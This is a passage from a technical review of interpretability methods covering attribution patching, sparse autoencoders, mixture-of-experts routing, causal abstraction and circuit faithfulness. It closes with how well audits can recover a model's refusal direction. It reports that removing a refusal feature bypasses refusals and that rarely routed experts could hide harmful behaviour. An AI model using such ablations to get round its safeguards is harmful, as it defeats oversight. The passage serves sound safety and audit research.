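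In a test on 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect 4.4-fold. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and correcting the estimate moved it up to 12th.

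The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The method in the last column splits δ into five steps and corrects the estimate at each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, which named person receives something | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
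| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, which named person receives something | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well on some tasks but barely works on factual recall. In the Pythia case, δ was so large that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the layers after the component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. A researcher therefore can't judge an estimate from the component alone.

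All of this assumes that M is smooth. In the k = 1 example, the second derivative is also zero, so the correction adds nothing. Integrated gradients, a method that averages derivatives along the path of the change, predicts a change of only 0.01 when the true change is 2.02, because the derivative of the second coefficient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half. Zhang and Wang leave the effect of an autoencoder's TopK step to future work.

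### How often the selection changes

Attribution graphs, such as the circuit diagrams of Ameisen and colleagues, use derivatives to estimate how a change in one feature affects features at later layers. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Karl Li, 2026) tested such estimates on TopK autoencoders at neighbouring layers of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M.

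Li defines a feature's margin as how far its score must move, with all other scores fixed, before the selection changes. For a selected feature, the margin is its score minus the highest unselected score. For an unselected feature, it is its score minus the lowest selected score, so the margin is negative. If the competing score is below zero, zero replaces it, since TopK keeps only positive scores. In the k = 1 example, the margins are 0.01 and −0.01.

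Removing a single feature changed the selection at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases across five public pairs of autoencoders. Features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. In a comparable pair of ReLU autoencoders, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of that change.

The standard attribution graph misses these changes because it adjusts only the features selected before the intervention. Li's alternative, the margin graph, uses the same derivatives to predict every feature's new score and then applies the TopK rule again. The table compares the two graphs on the main pair, at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. The error is the length of the difference between the predicted and true coefficient changes, divided by the length of the true change. Predicting no change would give an error of 1.

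| Strength left in the feature | Selection changes | Median error, standard graph | Median error, selection redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (removed) | 84% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.702 | 0.042 |
| 90% | 22% | 0.017 | 0.010 |

For a smooth function, halving a small intervention should roughly halve the relative error of a derivative-based estimate. Halving the interventions reduced the standard graph's error only from 0.739 to 0.702, because most of them still changed the selection.

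Li also proves that redoing the selection gives exactly the right coefficients, for an intervention of any size, if no scores are tied and the transformer layer between the two autoencoders responds linearly along the intervention. The predicted scores are then exact, so the selection based on them is too. Real layers respond nonlinearly, which accounts for the remaining error of 0.121.

The margin graph can lose its advantage when the intervention is large. When Li removed all 16 selected features at once, the margin graph had an error of 0.670 and the standard graph 0.631. Rerunning the layer gives the exact answer and was faster, taking 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions on a GPU, compared with 10.3 for the margin graph. Rerunning the layer is therefore better for someone who needs only the new coefficients.

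### Why better feature predictions gave worse output predictions

Li next tested whether more accurate coefficients also give better predictions of what the model does. The prompts had the form "The author near the cabinets", after which the model should prefer "is" to "are". For each intervention on a feature at layer 3, Li put the predicted layer-4 coefficients into the model and measured how much the logit difference between the two verbs changed. The table shows how far this change was from the one the intervention itself caused.

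| Coefficients put into the model | Mean error (logits) |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact coefficients | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worse than predicting no change. Its remaining coefficient errors can't be the main reason, since the exact coefficients did almost as badly.

The problem is that Li's test kept the reconstruction error at its old value. In the k = 1 example, suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the scores changed because the model's activation moved by 0.02. The reconstruction jumps by 2.85, so the reconstruction error must jump by almost the same amount in the opposite direction. Without that cancelling jump, the activation in the test moves by 2.85 instead of 0.02.

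In the public TopK autoencoders, the features that entered or left the active set produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own activation change. The standard graph predicted the output better because it left these changes out. It was still inaccurate, with an error about 60% as large as the average change it was used to predict. The test covers one task and one pair of autoencoders on a very small model, so the ranking could differ elsewhere.

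The missing cancellation also affects predictions that pass through several layers. Li predicted coefficients two layers ahead by decoding the predicted change at the middle layer and passing it on. The median error was 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. When Li passed the derivatives through both layers without decoding at the middle one and selected features only at the end, the error was 0.053. Researchers who hold error nodes fixed while they switch features on and off may omit a similar cancellation.

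Features near the cutoff also make descriptions less repeatable. Two equally accurate autoencoders can give different lists of active features for the same token. Li trained autoencoders on the same layers from different random starting points and got nearly the same FVU each time. Combinations of one autoencoder's features could reproduce 85% of another's attribution graph, measured by squared size. This fell to 47% when Li allowed only the features that the first autoencoder had selected on the given token. Restoring the 10% of its unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop.

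### Expert routing

Pythia-70M itself has no TopK step, so the jumps above occurred only in the description of the model. Mixture-of-experts models do have such a step. Each of their layers has many MLPs, called experts, instead of a single one. A router scores the experts for each token, runs the top k and adds up their outputs using weights that depend on the scores.

Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that selecting a few experts for each input makes the network itself discontinuous. The space of activations divides into regions that each use one set of experts, and the output can jump at the borders. They prove that an activation moved by continual random noise will eventually reach a border, and that the first one it reaches is almost certainly a tie between just two experts. They also propose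 blending in experts that are close to the cutoff so that the output changes continuously.

At a two-way tie, the output jumps by the weight of the tied expert multiplied by the difference between the two experts' outputs. If the weight is 5% and the outputs are 10 apart, the jump is 0.5. Switching experts can therefore do little harm if the expert has a low weight or its replacement produces a similar output.

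The selected experts can't change if every router score moves by less than half the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected score. A large enough lead protects the most likely output token in the same way. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that the same error can leave the experts unchanged at one token and replace some of them at another with a smaller gap.

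In practice the gaps are small. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured them in OLMoE, which runs 8 of 64 experts for each token, and in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which runs 8 of 128. The median gap was 0.047 to 0.078 in logit units. Compressing the models to 4 bits per weight, or adding comparable noise, changed the set of selected experts in 40% to 57% of cases. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026) reports a similar rate for OLMoE, where 4-bit compression replaced an average of 0.53 experts out of eight and 8-bit compression replaced 0.22.

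Results for random noise vary widely. In *L2R* (2026), a standard router kept its top expert 97.4% of the time under slight noise. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), the sets of experts chosen before and after noise overlapped by 0.65 on average, where 1 means identical sets. The studies used different models, noise and measures, so neither figure is a general rate.

Even rounding can change which experts process a token. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for training language models, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 during generation but to experts 2 and 8 when the training software processes the same text with the same weights. Developers now often record the experts selected during generation and reuse them in training, a method from *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025). Interpretability researchers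 could also reuse recorded experts to separate the smooth part of an error from its effect on routing. But a replacement model with fixed experts would not show which experts the original model would select after an intervention.

### How much routing changes affect the output

Many routing changes do little damage on average. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* attributes only 2.7% of the quality lost through compression to routing, because the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts do nearly the same thing. Felicio ran compressed models with the original routing restored and found that routing accounted for 7% to 15% of the changes in the most likely token at 4 bits. At 8 bits, routing accounted for 48% to 66%, although exact ties in the router's 16-bit arithmetic may explain some of that.

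In a pilot study of OLMoE, Gu (2026), *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, found that routing changes accounted for a larger share of the damage, about 31%. Gu compressed the stored attention data from earlier tokens to 4 bits and left the weights unchanged. The effects on individual tokens were much larger than the average, because routing changes increased the loss on some tokens and reduced it on others, and these effects nearly cancelled.

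A small router margin helped detect that the choice of experts had changed, but not whether the change was harmful. Gu measured how often the margin ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where chance is 0.5. The score was 0.772 for detecting changed experts and 0.490 for telling harmful changes from helpful ones.

### Changes in the output token

Next-token probabilities change smoothly, but even a small change in them can change which token is most likely. Felicio measured how often the most likely token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The rate was close to the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. The median ratio between the two was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29.

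KL divergence was a less reliable guide. It grows with the square of a small change in the logits, so the rate of changed tokens grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, and halving the divergence removes only about 30% of the changes. The multiplier on the square root varied from 0.13 to 0.57 between models and types of text. If the same relation holds for sparse autoencoders, which Felicio did not test, the Gemma autoencoder's divergence of 0.10 would mean that the most likely token changes at between 4% and 18% of positions.

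### Which jumps matter for which claims

Jumps in the network matter for claims about average behaviour, and a test that runs the whole model on representative text includes them. Jumps in which features an autoencoder selects matter only if the test feeds the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the model. Average loss is a poor measure of the effect of jumps because harmful and helpful routing changes can cancel out. Counting changed outputs avoids this cancellation.

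A claim about a mixture-of-experts model that covers every input has to account for every routing decision. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves that a chain of changed selections can't start as long as the accumulated error stays within the margin at every step. This is hard to guarantee. With the median gaps that Felicio measured, half of all decisions would need errors below about 0.02 to 0.04 in every router score. A model with 40 mixture-of-experts layers makes 20,000 routing decisions on a 500-token prompt. A proof could instead allow for some changes of expert and count each jump as a new error in the layer-sum formula, but it would then need a limit on how much the experts' outputs differ.

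Claims about mechanisms are the most vulnerable to sudden changes in which features the description includes. Removing feature A can make feature B appear at the next layer even if A does not suppress B. B may have been just below the cutoff and entered only because another feature's score fell slightly. Researchers can check this by looking at the scores before selection and by testing whether the model's own activation changed about as much as the description did.

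Both kinds of jump can undermine a claim that something is absent. In the k = 1 example, the autoencoder gives a coefficient of zero to a feature whose score is 2.00, almost as high as the selected feature's. A list of active features is therefore weak evidence that the others are absent, unless it also gives the margins by which they missed selection. In a mixture-of-experts model, a harmful behaviour could depend on an expert that the router never selects during testing, and a small change in the router's scores could activate that expert.

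## Tests of whether a close match has the right mechanism

An approximation can match a network on every input and still describe the wrong computation. Take two formulas that combine three true-or-false values:

y = (A and B) or C

y = (A or C) and (B or C)

The formulas "(A and B) or C" and "(A or C) and (B or C)" give the same answer in all eight cases, but the first computes "A and B" as an intermediate step, while the second computes "A or C" and "B or C". *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on a task with this structure. The training data contained only questions and answers, so the model could have learned either formula, and no measure of output error could have revealed which. A verified circuit has the same limitation, because its guarantee covers only outputs.

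Changing an intermediate value can distinguish the two formulas. Suppose A and B are false and C is true, so both formulas give "true". In the first formula, replacing the value of "A and B" with its value from any other input does not change the answer, since C is still true. In the second, replacing the value of "A or C" with its value from an input where everything is false changes the answer to "false".

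### Causal abstraction and its error

Causal abstraction is a formal version of this test. It compares the network with an algorithm whose steps have names, such as "A and B". A map, τ, translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching change in the algorithm.

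Explanations of real networks rarely pass exactly, so researchers measure how far apart the two results are. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, define the error as

error = agg_ρ agg_ι D(τ(network after ι), algorithm after ω(ι))

Here ι is a change to the network, ω(ι) is the matching change to the algorithm, and D measures the distance between the two distributions of results. The environment ρ describes the randomness that enters both systems from outside, which for a language model would include the distribution of prompts. Each "agg" is either an average or a worst case.

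Most earlier work fixes one environment and takes the average or worst-case error over interventions. Felekis and colleagues average the error over interventions, then take the worst case over a range of environments close to the observed one. If this error is small, it stays small under moderate shifts in the prompts, but a few interventions on which the explanation fails badly would hardly raise it.

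Researchers usually test language models with interchange interventions. They run the network on a source input, copy the part of the activation thought to hold a variable, insert it into a run on a base input, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps whose outcome the algorithm predicts correctly.

A wrong algorithm can score well above zero. Suppose a network uses the first formula, but a researcher thinks it uses the second and takes the location of "A and B" to be the location of "A or C". With eight equally likely inputs, there are 64 pairs of base and source inputs. The mistake can be detected only on the 20 pairs where the two formulas predict different answers. They predict the same answer on the other 44, so the mistaken explanation has an accuracy of 69%.

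### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Networks rarely dedicate a neuron to a single variable, so researchers apply an invertible map to the activation and look for the variables in the result. They usually use only linear maps, which assumes that the network stores each variable along certain directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without the restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

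- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values some input can produce, which is the kind researchers normally make. Its conditions are fairly mild. The earlier result from Nikolaou and colleagues supports the second condition for transformers. The third can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

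Roughly, the theorem holds because a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the map can match that activation to the values the algorithm would compute for the input. After a swap, the map can return an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to supply distinct activations. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

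Another test used the task of working out which of two named people receives something. The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. Trained non-linear maps aligned it with 100% accuracy to Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also aligned it, less accurately, to two small trained models that had never learned the task.

An untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is no evidence about what training produced. Linear maps were less prone to this problem. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, only began to solve the task at around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect at every stage of training. A linear map came close only at the end. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy,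 so they may also have learned part of the task.

Another control is to test the map on new data, but unseen prompts can still be too similar to the training data. The non-linear maps worked on unseen prompts with names from their training data, but had low accuracy when the names were also new.

The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, while an unrestricted map can find variables that the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity between the two.

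### Perfect reconstructions with different features

Sparse autoencoders have linear decoders, which rules out the most flexible maps. Even so, sparse autoencoders with different features can reconstruct the same activations perfectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) proves this for the simplest case, in which every activation is a multiple of a single direction v.

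A single feature along v can exactly reconstruct any positive multiple of v. Two features that point 60° away from v on opposite sides can do the same if each has the same coefficient as the single feature. Their sideways parts cancel, and their parts along v add up to the right length. Other angles and sideways directions also work with suitable coefficients, so infinitely many TopK autoencoders have zero error. The proof needs only three dimensions and a dictionary of four features, with two allowed to be active at once. It also shows that two autoencoders with zero error can have features that are almost perpendicular to each other's.

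Removing these features to measure their importance can also mislead. If the two features each point 80° away from v, removing one leaves an error 2.9 times as long as the activation, because nothing cancels the remaining feature's sideways part. Removing both leaves an error only as long as the activation.

Real language models come close to this simple case. In the middle layers of the models Delisle and Tan studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction because of the massive outliers described earlier. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starts and ranked the features by how much removing each one increased the loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

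The dominant direction also inflates reconstruction scores. Autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

A penalty on the size of the coefficients favours the single aligned feature, because replacing it with two features, each at 60° to it, takes coefficients that add up to twice as much. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%. It changed the reconstruction error and the number of active features by less than 1%, so you couldn't have told from either number which set of features was better.

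Agreement between runs doesn't show that the network uses the features, so Delisle and Tan also tried using five of the top 50 features to change the model's behavior. The aim was to switch its preferred verb between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed, but not when another noun did. Features from ordinary autoencoders never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the success rates rose to 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0%, so most attempts still failed in every model.

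### Known features and random baselines

The true features of a real model are unknown, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) first used artificial activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 features from a set of 3,200. Some features were active in about 6% of samples, and the rarest in about 3 in a million. The autoencoders had the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

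All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Autoencoders like these would probably miss a feature that responds only to a rare trigger.

TopK also did far better when all 3,200 features were equally common, recovering 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of them and still explained about 67% of the variance. The failure therefore depends on the type of autoencoder. Real features also tend to occur together, unlike these artificial ones.

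On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions that could learn less. One kept its feature directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder fixed. The third, a "soft-frozen" version, could move each feature direction only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The results below are for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

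| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability of features (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one feature (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

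The soft-frozen version almost matches full training, but its directions can still move substantially from their random starting points. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a new component 60% as long as the whole vector. The two fully frozen versions are a stricter comparison. They do clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so training contributes something that these two tests can detect.

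The single-feature test barely distinguishes learned directions from random ones, because among over 70,000 features, one is likely to correlate with almost any broad concept. In the benchmark study discussed earlier, Chanin found a version of this test to be the most reliable of those examined, but a score can be repeatable without measuring whether the features are real. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

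### A transcoder that memorises an example

Transcoders carry a further risk because they stand in for a computation, not just the activation it produces. Olah (2025) gives a small example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

The model in the example takes the absolute value of each coordinate, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learns these two features for each coordinate. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that detects this particular input and produces the whole output. The model has no such feature, but the transcoder learns it because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

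The transcoder and the model give the same output on the repeated input but respond differently when it changes. Suppose the memorising feature writes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. At (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which matches the model. At (0.9, 1, 1) the model gives (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Anyone who used the transcoder to explain the model would wrongly conclude that each of these outputs depends on all three inputs.

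This difference also appears in the Jacobians of the model and the transcoder. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians,

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

and estimated it cheaply by multiplying both matrices by random vectors. The memorising feature disappeared, although some of the remaining features were slightly distorted.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured low similarity between the Jacobians of real transcoders and MLPs. This could be a sign of the same problem, but it could also be partly harmless. Olah expects that when several neurons share many features, the model's own Jacobian contains small effects that a good explanation should leave out. A perfect match is therefore not the goal, and nobody has established how large a mismatch is acceptable.

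### Circuits tested on the model's mistakes

Researchers usually choose a task the model does well and look for a circuit that also does it well. But the circuit may solve the task in a different way than the model does. Inputs the model gets wrong provide a better test, because the circuit has to reproduce the same wrong answers.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, using GPT-2 Small and the task of choosing which of two people receives something. The model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. The table shows how often each of four circuits chose the same name as the model when the researchers replaced the parts of the model outside the circuit with averages.

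| Circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 attention heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

When the model picks the wrong one of the two names, the circuits mostly pick the correct one, so they agree with the model less than half the time, which is worse than a coin flip. The circuit found by hand still agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts because the model's errors are so rare.

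The rarity of errors does not fully explain the gap between agreement on errors and agreement on correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the weight in the search for an ACDC circuit, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Models also tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, so a small difference in the circuit could reverse the choice. Comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins narrowed or removed the gap in several other tasks, but the gap remained for every circuit in the table. Some circuits did reproduce errors well, such as an EAP-IG circuit that reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers on a task about Python documentation.

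To find out what was missing from the circuit found by hand, Zhang and colleagues added back the outputs of selected attention heads at selected positions. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%, and favouring the wrong name by a fixed amount raised it to 20.4%.

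The restored parts carried information the task does not require. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, replacing information about the object with information from the word "snack" made the circuit produce the correct name. The object someone gives should not affect who receives it, but it influenced the model's answer. A circuit chosen for its success at the task had omitted this influence.

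This omission is serious for safety because the behaviour that needs explaining is often a failure. Reproducing the network's errors is a necessary test but not a sufficient one, since a circuit could match every mistake through a different mechanism.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Researchers often have several candidate circuits and keep the one with the highest faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the higher-scoring circuit behaves more like the model.

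The comparison used pairs of circuits of equal size from the same search method. Each circuit's score was its KL divergence from the model on 100 prompts, where lower is better. The measure of behaviour was mainly how often the circuit gave the model's answer on 100 other prompts, with omitted signals replaced by activations from different prompts. The table shows how often the circuit with the better score behaved worse, for each of four tasks and each way of replacing the omitted signals during scoring. The numbers in brackets show how much worse it behaved on average in those cases, in percentage points.

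| Search method | Activations from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Choosing at random would get about half of the pairs wrong, or fewer if there are ties. The error rates in the first column are clearly lower, and the losses there are only one or two points. Each circuit ran three times on each prompt, so where a prompt has one answer, a point is about three answers out of 300, and chance may account for some of the reversals. The losses with zeros can be much larger. In circuits that Geng and colleagues made by editing known ones, choosing by the score with zeros gave the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs on a number-comparison task, with an average loss of 25.5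 points.

Their explanation is that replacing the omitted signals changes the conditions in which the circuit runs. A circuit may score well because it tolerates the replacements, even if it behaves less like the intact model. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that the score ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts and restored some of the original signals. This reversed the ranking on both sets in 96 pairs. The search tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, so the result shows that replaced signals can cause a wrong ranking, but not how often they are the main cause.

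The behavioural measure also comes from running circuits with replaced signals. It provides a fixed standard for comparing scores but does not show the mechanism directly.

### Dividing inputs by whether the explanation holds

An explanation with an accuracy of 78% could be slightly wrong everywhere, or right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li and colleagues developed a way to tell these cases apart. They keep only inputs that the model answers correctly and treat each one as a point in a graph. They connect two points if swapping activations between them, in either direction, has the effect the explanation predicts. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it.

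In the logic task from the start of this section, the first hypothesis was that an early location held the final answer, y. This hypothesis had an accuracy of about 78%. It worked for a group of inputs in which "A and B" was almost always false, so y almost always equaled C. This suggested that the location held only C. A short calculation supports this, since if the location held C, the hypothesis that it holds y would have an accuracy of 81%.

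Li and colleagues then added "A and B" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which separated that variable into A and B. They concluded that the model uses the first formula.

They also applied the method to pretrained models. Gemma 2 2B read a list of ten groups, such as people and the drinks they were pouring, and answered a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the group's position in the list. This held for the first three groups and the last one, but failed for those in the middle. A classifier based on SAE features identified new inputs where the hypothesis held, and swaps among those inputs had an accuracy of 98%.

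High accuracy within a group does not always support the explanation. Li and colleagues tested a set of directions in Llama 3.1 8B that supposedly encoded the language spoken in a city. Accuracy was 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so even directions with no information about language would pass that test. The researchers concluded that the directions separate a few major languages without representing language in general.

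Keeping only the inputs that the model answers correctly makes it easier to attribute failures to the explanation, but it also removes the mistakes that Zhang and colleagues found informative. Someone investigating a harmful behaviour would need to include the inputs that produce it.

### Choosing interventions that separate the candidates

An intervention can rule out one explanation in favor of another only if the two predict different results. Consider the first section's claim that a model refuses to write password-stealing malware because it represents the request as harmful, not because it reacts to the word "password". Suppose a researcher has found a location that may encode either the harmfulness or the word, and replaces its activation on the malware request with its activation on another prompt.

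| Source of the copied activation | Prediction if the location holds "harmful" | Prediction if it holds "contains the word password" |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a cake recipe | Complies | Complies |
| A request for help resetting a password | Complies | Refuses |
| A harmful request without the word | Refuses | Complies |

Both explanations would predict the result for the cake recipe correctly, so including it would raise both their accuracies without helping to tell them apart. The other two prompts do separate them. The last prompt also checks for damage, because if the model still refuses, the swap has not simply disrupted the computation behind refusals.

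Results that match the middle column would rule out the explanation based on the word, but the location could still hold "resembles a request the model learned to refuse in training". That explanation predicts the same three results if the harmful prompts are of a familiar kind. To separate it from the first explanation, the researcher would need a harmful request unlike any in the training data.

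## Tests on safety behaviour, and how audits report what they left unexplained

A safety audit often concerns a single behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and the signal behind it may be a small part of the activation. Suppose one direction in the residual stream determines whether a model refuses, and this direction accounts for 0.5% of the activations' variance. An SAE with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 10% misses 20 times that much, so it may have lost the refusal signal entirely.

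It may also have kept most of the signal. An SAE that lost 10% of the variance in every direction would preserve 90% of the variance along this one. If a direction carries a share s of the variance, the FVU tells us only that

fraction lost along the direction ≤ FVU / s

Here the bound is 0.10 / 0.005 = 20. A value of 1 means the signal is gone, so the bound guarantees nothing. The FVU would have to be below 0.5% to guarantee that any of the signal survives, and below 0.05% to guarantee that 90% does. Larger SAEs are unlikely to reduce the FVU that far. At the rate Zhuo and colleagues measured for transcoders, halving the FVU takes about 76 times as many features, so going from 10% to 0.5% would take over 100 million times as many.

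The direction's share of the variance also depends on the text. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts lie a distance D apart along the direction and don't otherwise vary along it. If a fraction q of the prompts are harmful, the variance along the direction is q(1 − q)D². This is 0.25D² when half the prompts are harmful but only about 0.001D² when one in 1,000 is. A direction that carries 0.5% of the variance in the first case would carry about 0.002% in the second, if the rest of the variance stayed the same. Learning the direction therefore reduces the training loss very little for an SAE trained on text with few harmful requests.

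Real models may not have a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal and non-compliance have different directions, although steering along any of them made models refuse more in much the same way. A reconstruction could therefore preserve the signal for one kind of refusal but lose it for another.

### The refusal direction in two autoencoders

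Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested whether the training text matters this much. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Each was trained on 400 million tokens, one from the Pile, a large dataset of general text, and the other from a million conversations with chatbots. On chat text, the second SAE scored only moderately better on the usual measures.

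| Measure on chat text | SAE trained on chats | SAE trained on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 81.2% | 75.4% |
| Loss recovered | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Increase in loss | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Active features per token | 57 | 75 |

The researchers then computed the refusal direction, r, as the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, using 64 pairs. They passed the same activations through each SAE and computed the direction again from the reconstructions, which gave r̂. The relative error is

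‖r − r̂‖² / ‖r‖²

This measure is like an FVU for the one difference that matters. The SAE trained on chats had a much lower error, and its r̂ was much closer to the correct direction.

The chat SAE also described the direction r far more simply. The researchers took the features that differed most between harmful and harmless prompts and fitted a weighted sum of them to r. A single feature from the chat SAE fitted better than 32 from the general-text SAE. The chat SAE's two strongest positive features activated at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The general-text SAE's top feature often activated at the end of the assistant's replies, and its next one activated on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Someone looking for a refusal feature in the descriptions of the general-text SAE's top features could easily have concluded that there wasn't one.

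The general-text SAE still had a feature for mentions of harmful things, such as bombs, which the researchers considered a coarser version of the refusal feature. They removed each SAE's best refusal feature from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat SAE's feature bypassed refusals more effectively than removing the general-text SAE's feature, and slightly more effectively than removing r itself.

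Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in general text for the SAE to learn a feature for them, which fits the variance calculation above. The SAE's training text mattered more than whether the activations came from the base model, before chat training, or the chat model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on general text. The experiment covered one small model, with one SAE per dataset, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

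### Probes for harmful intent

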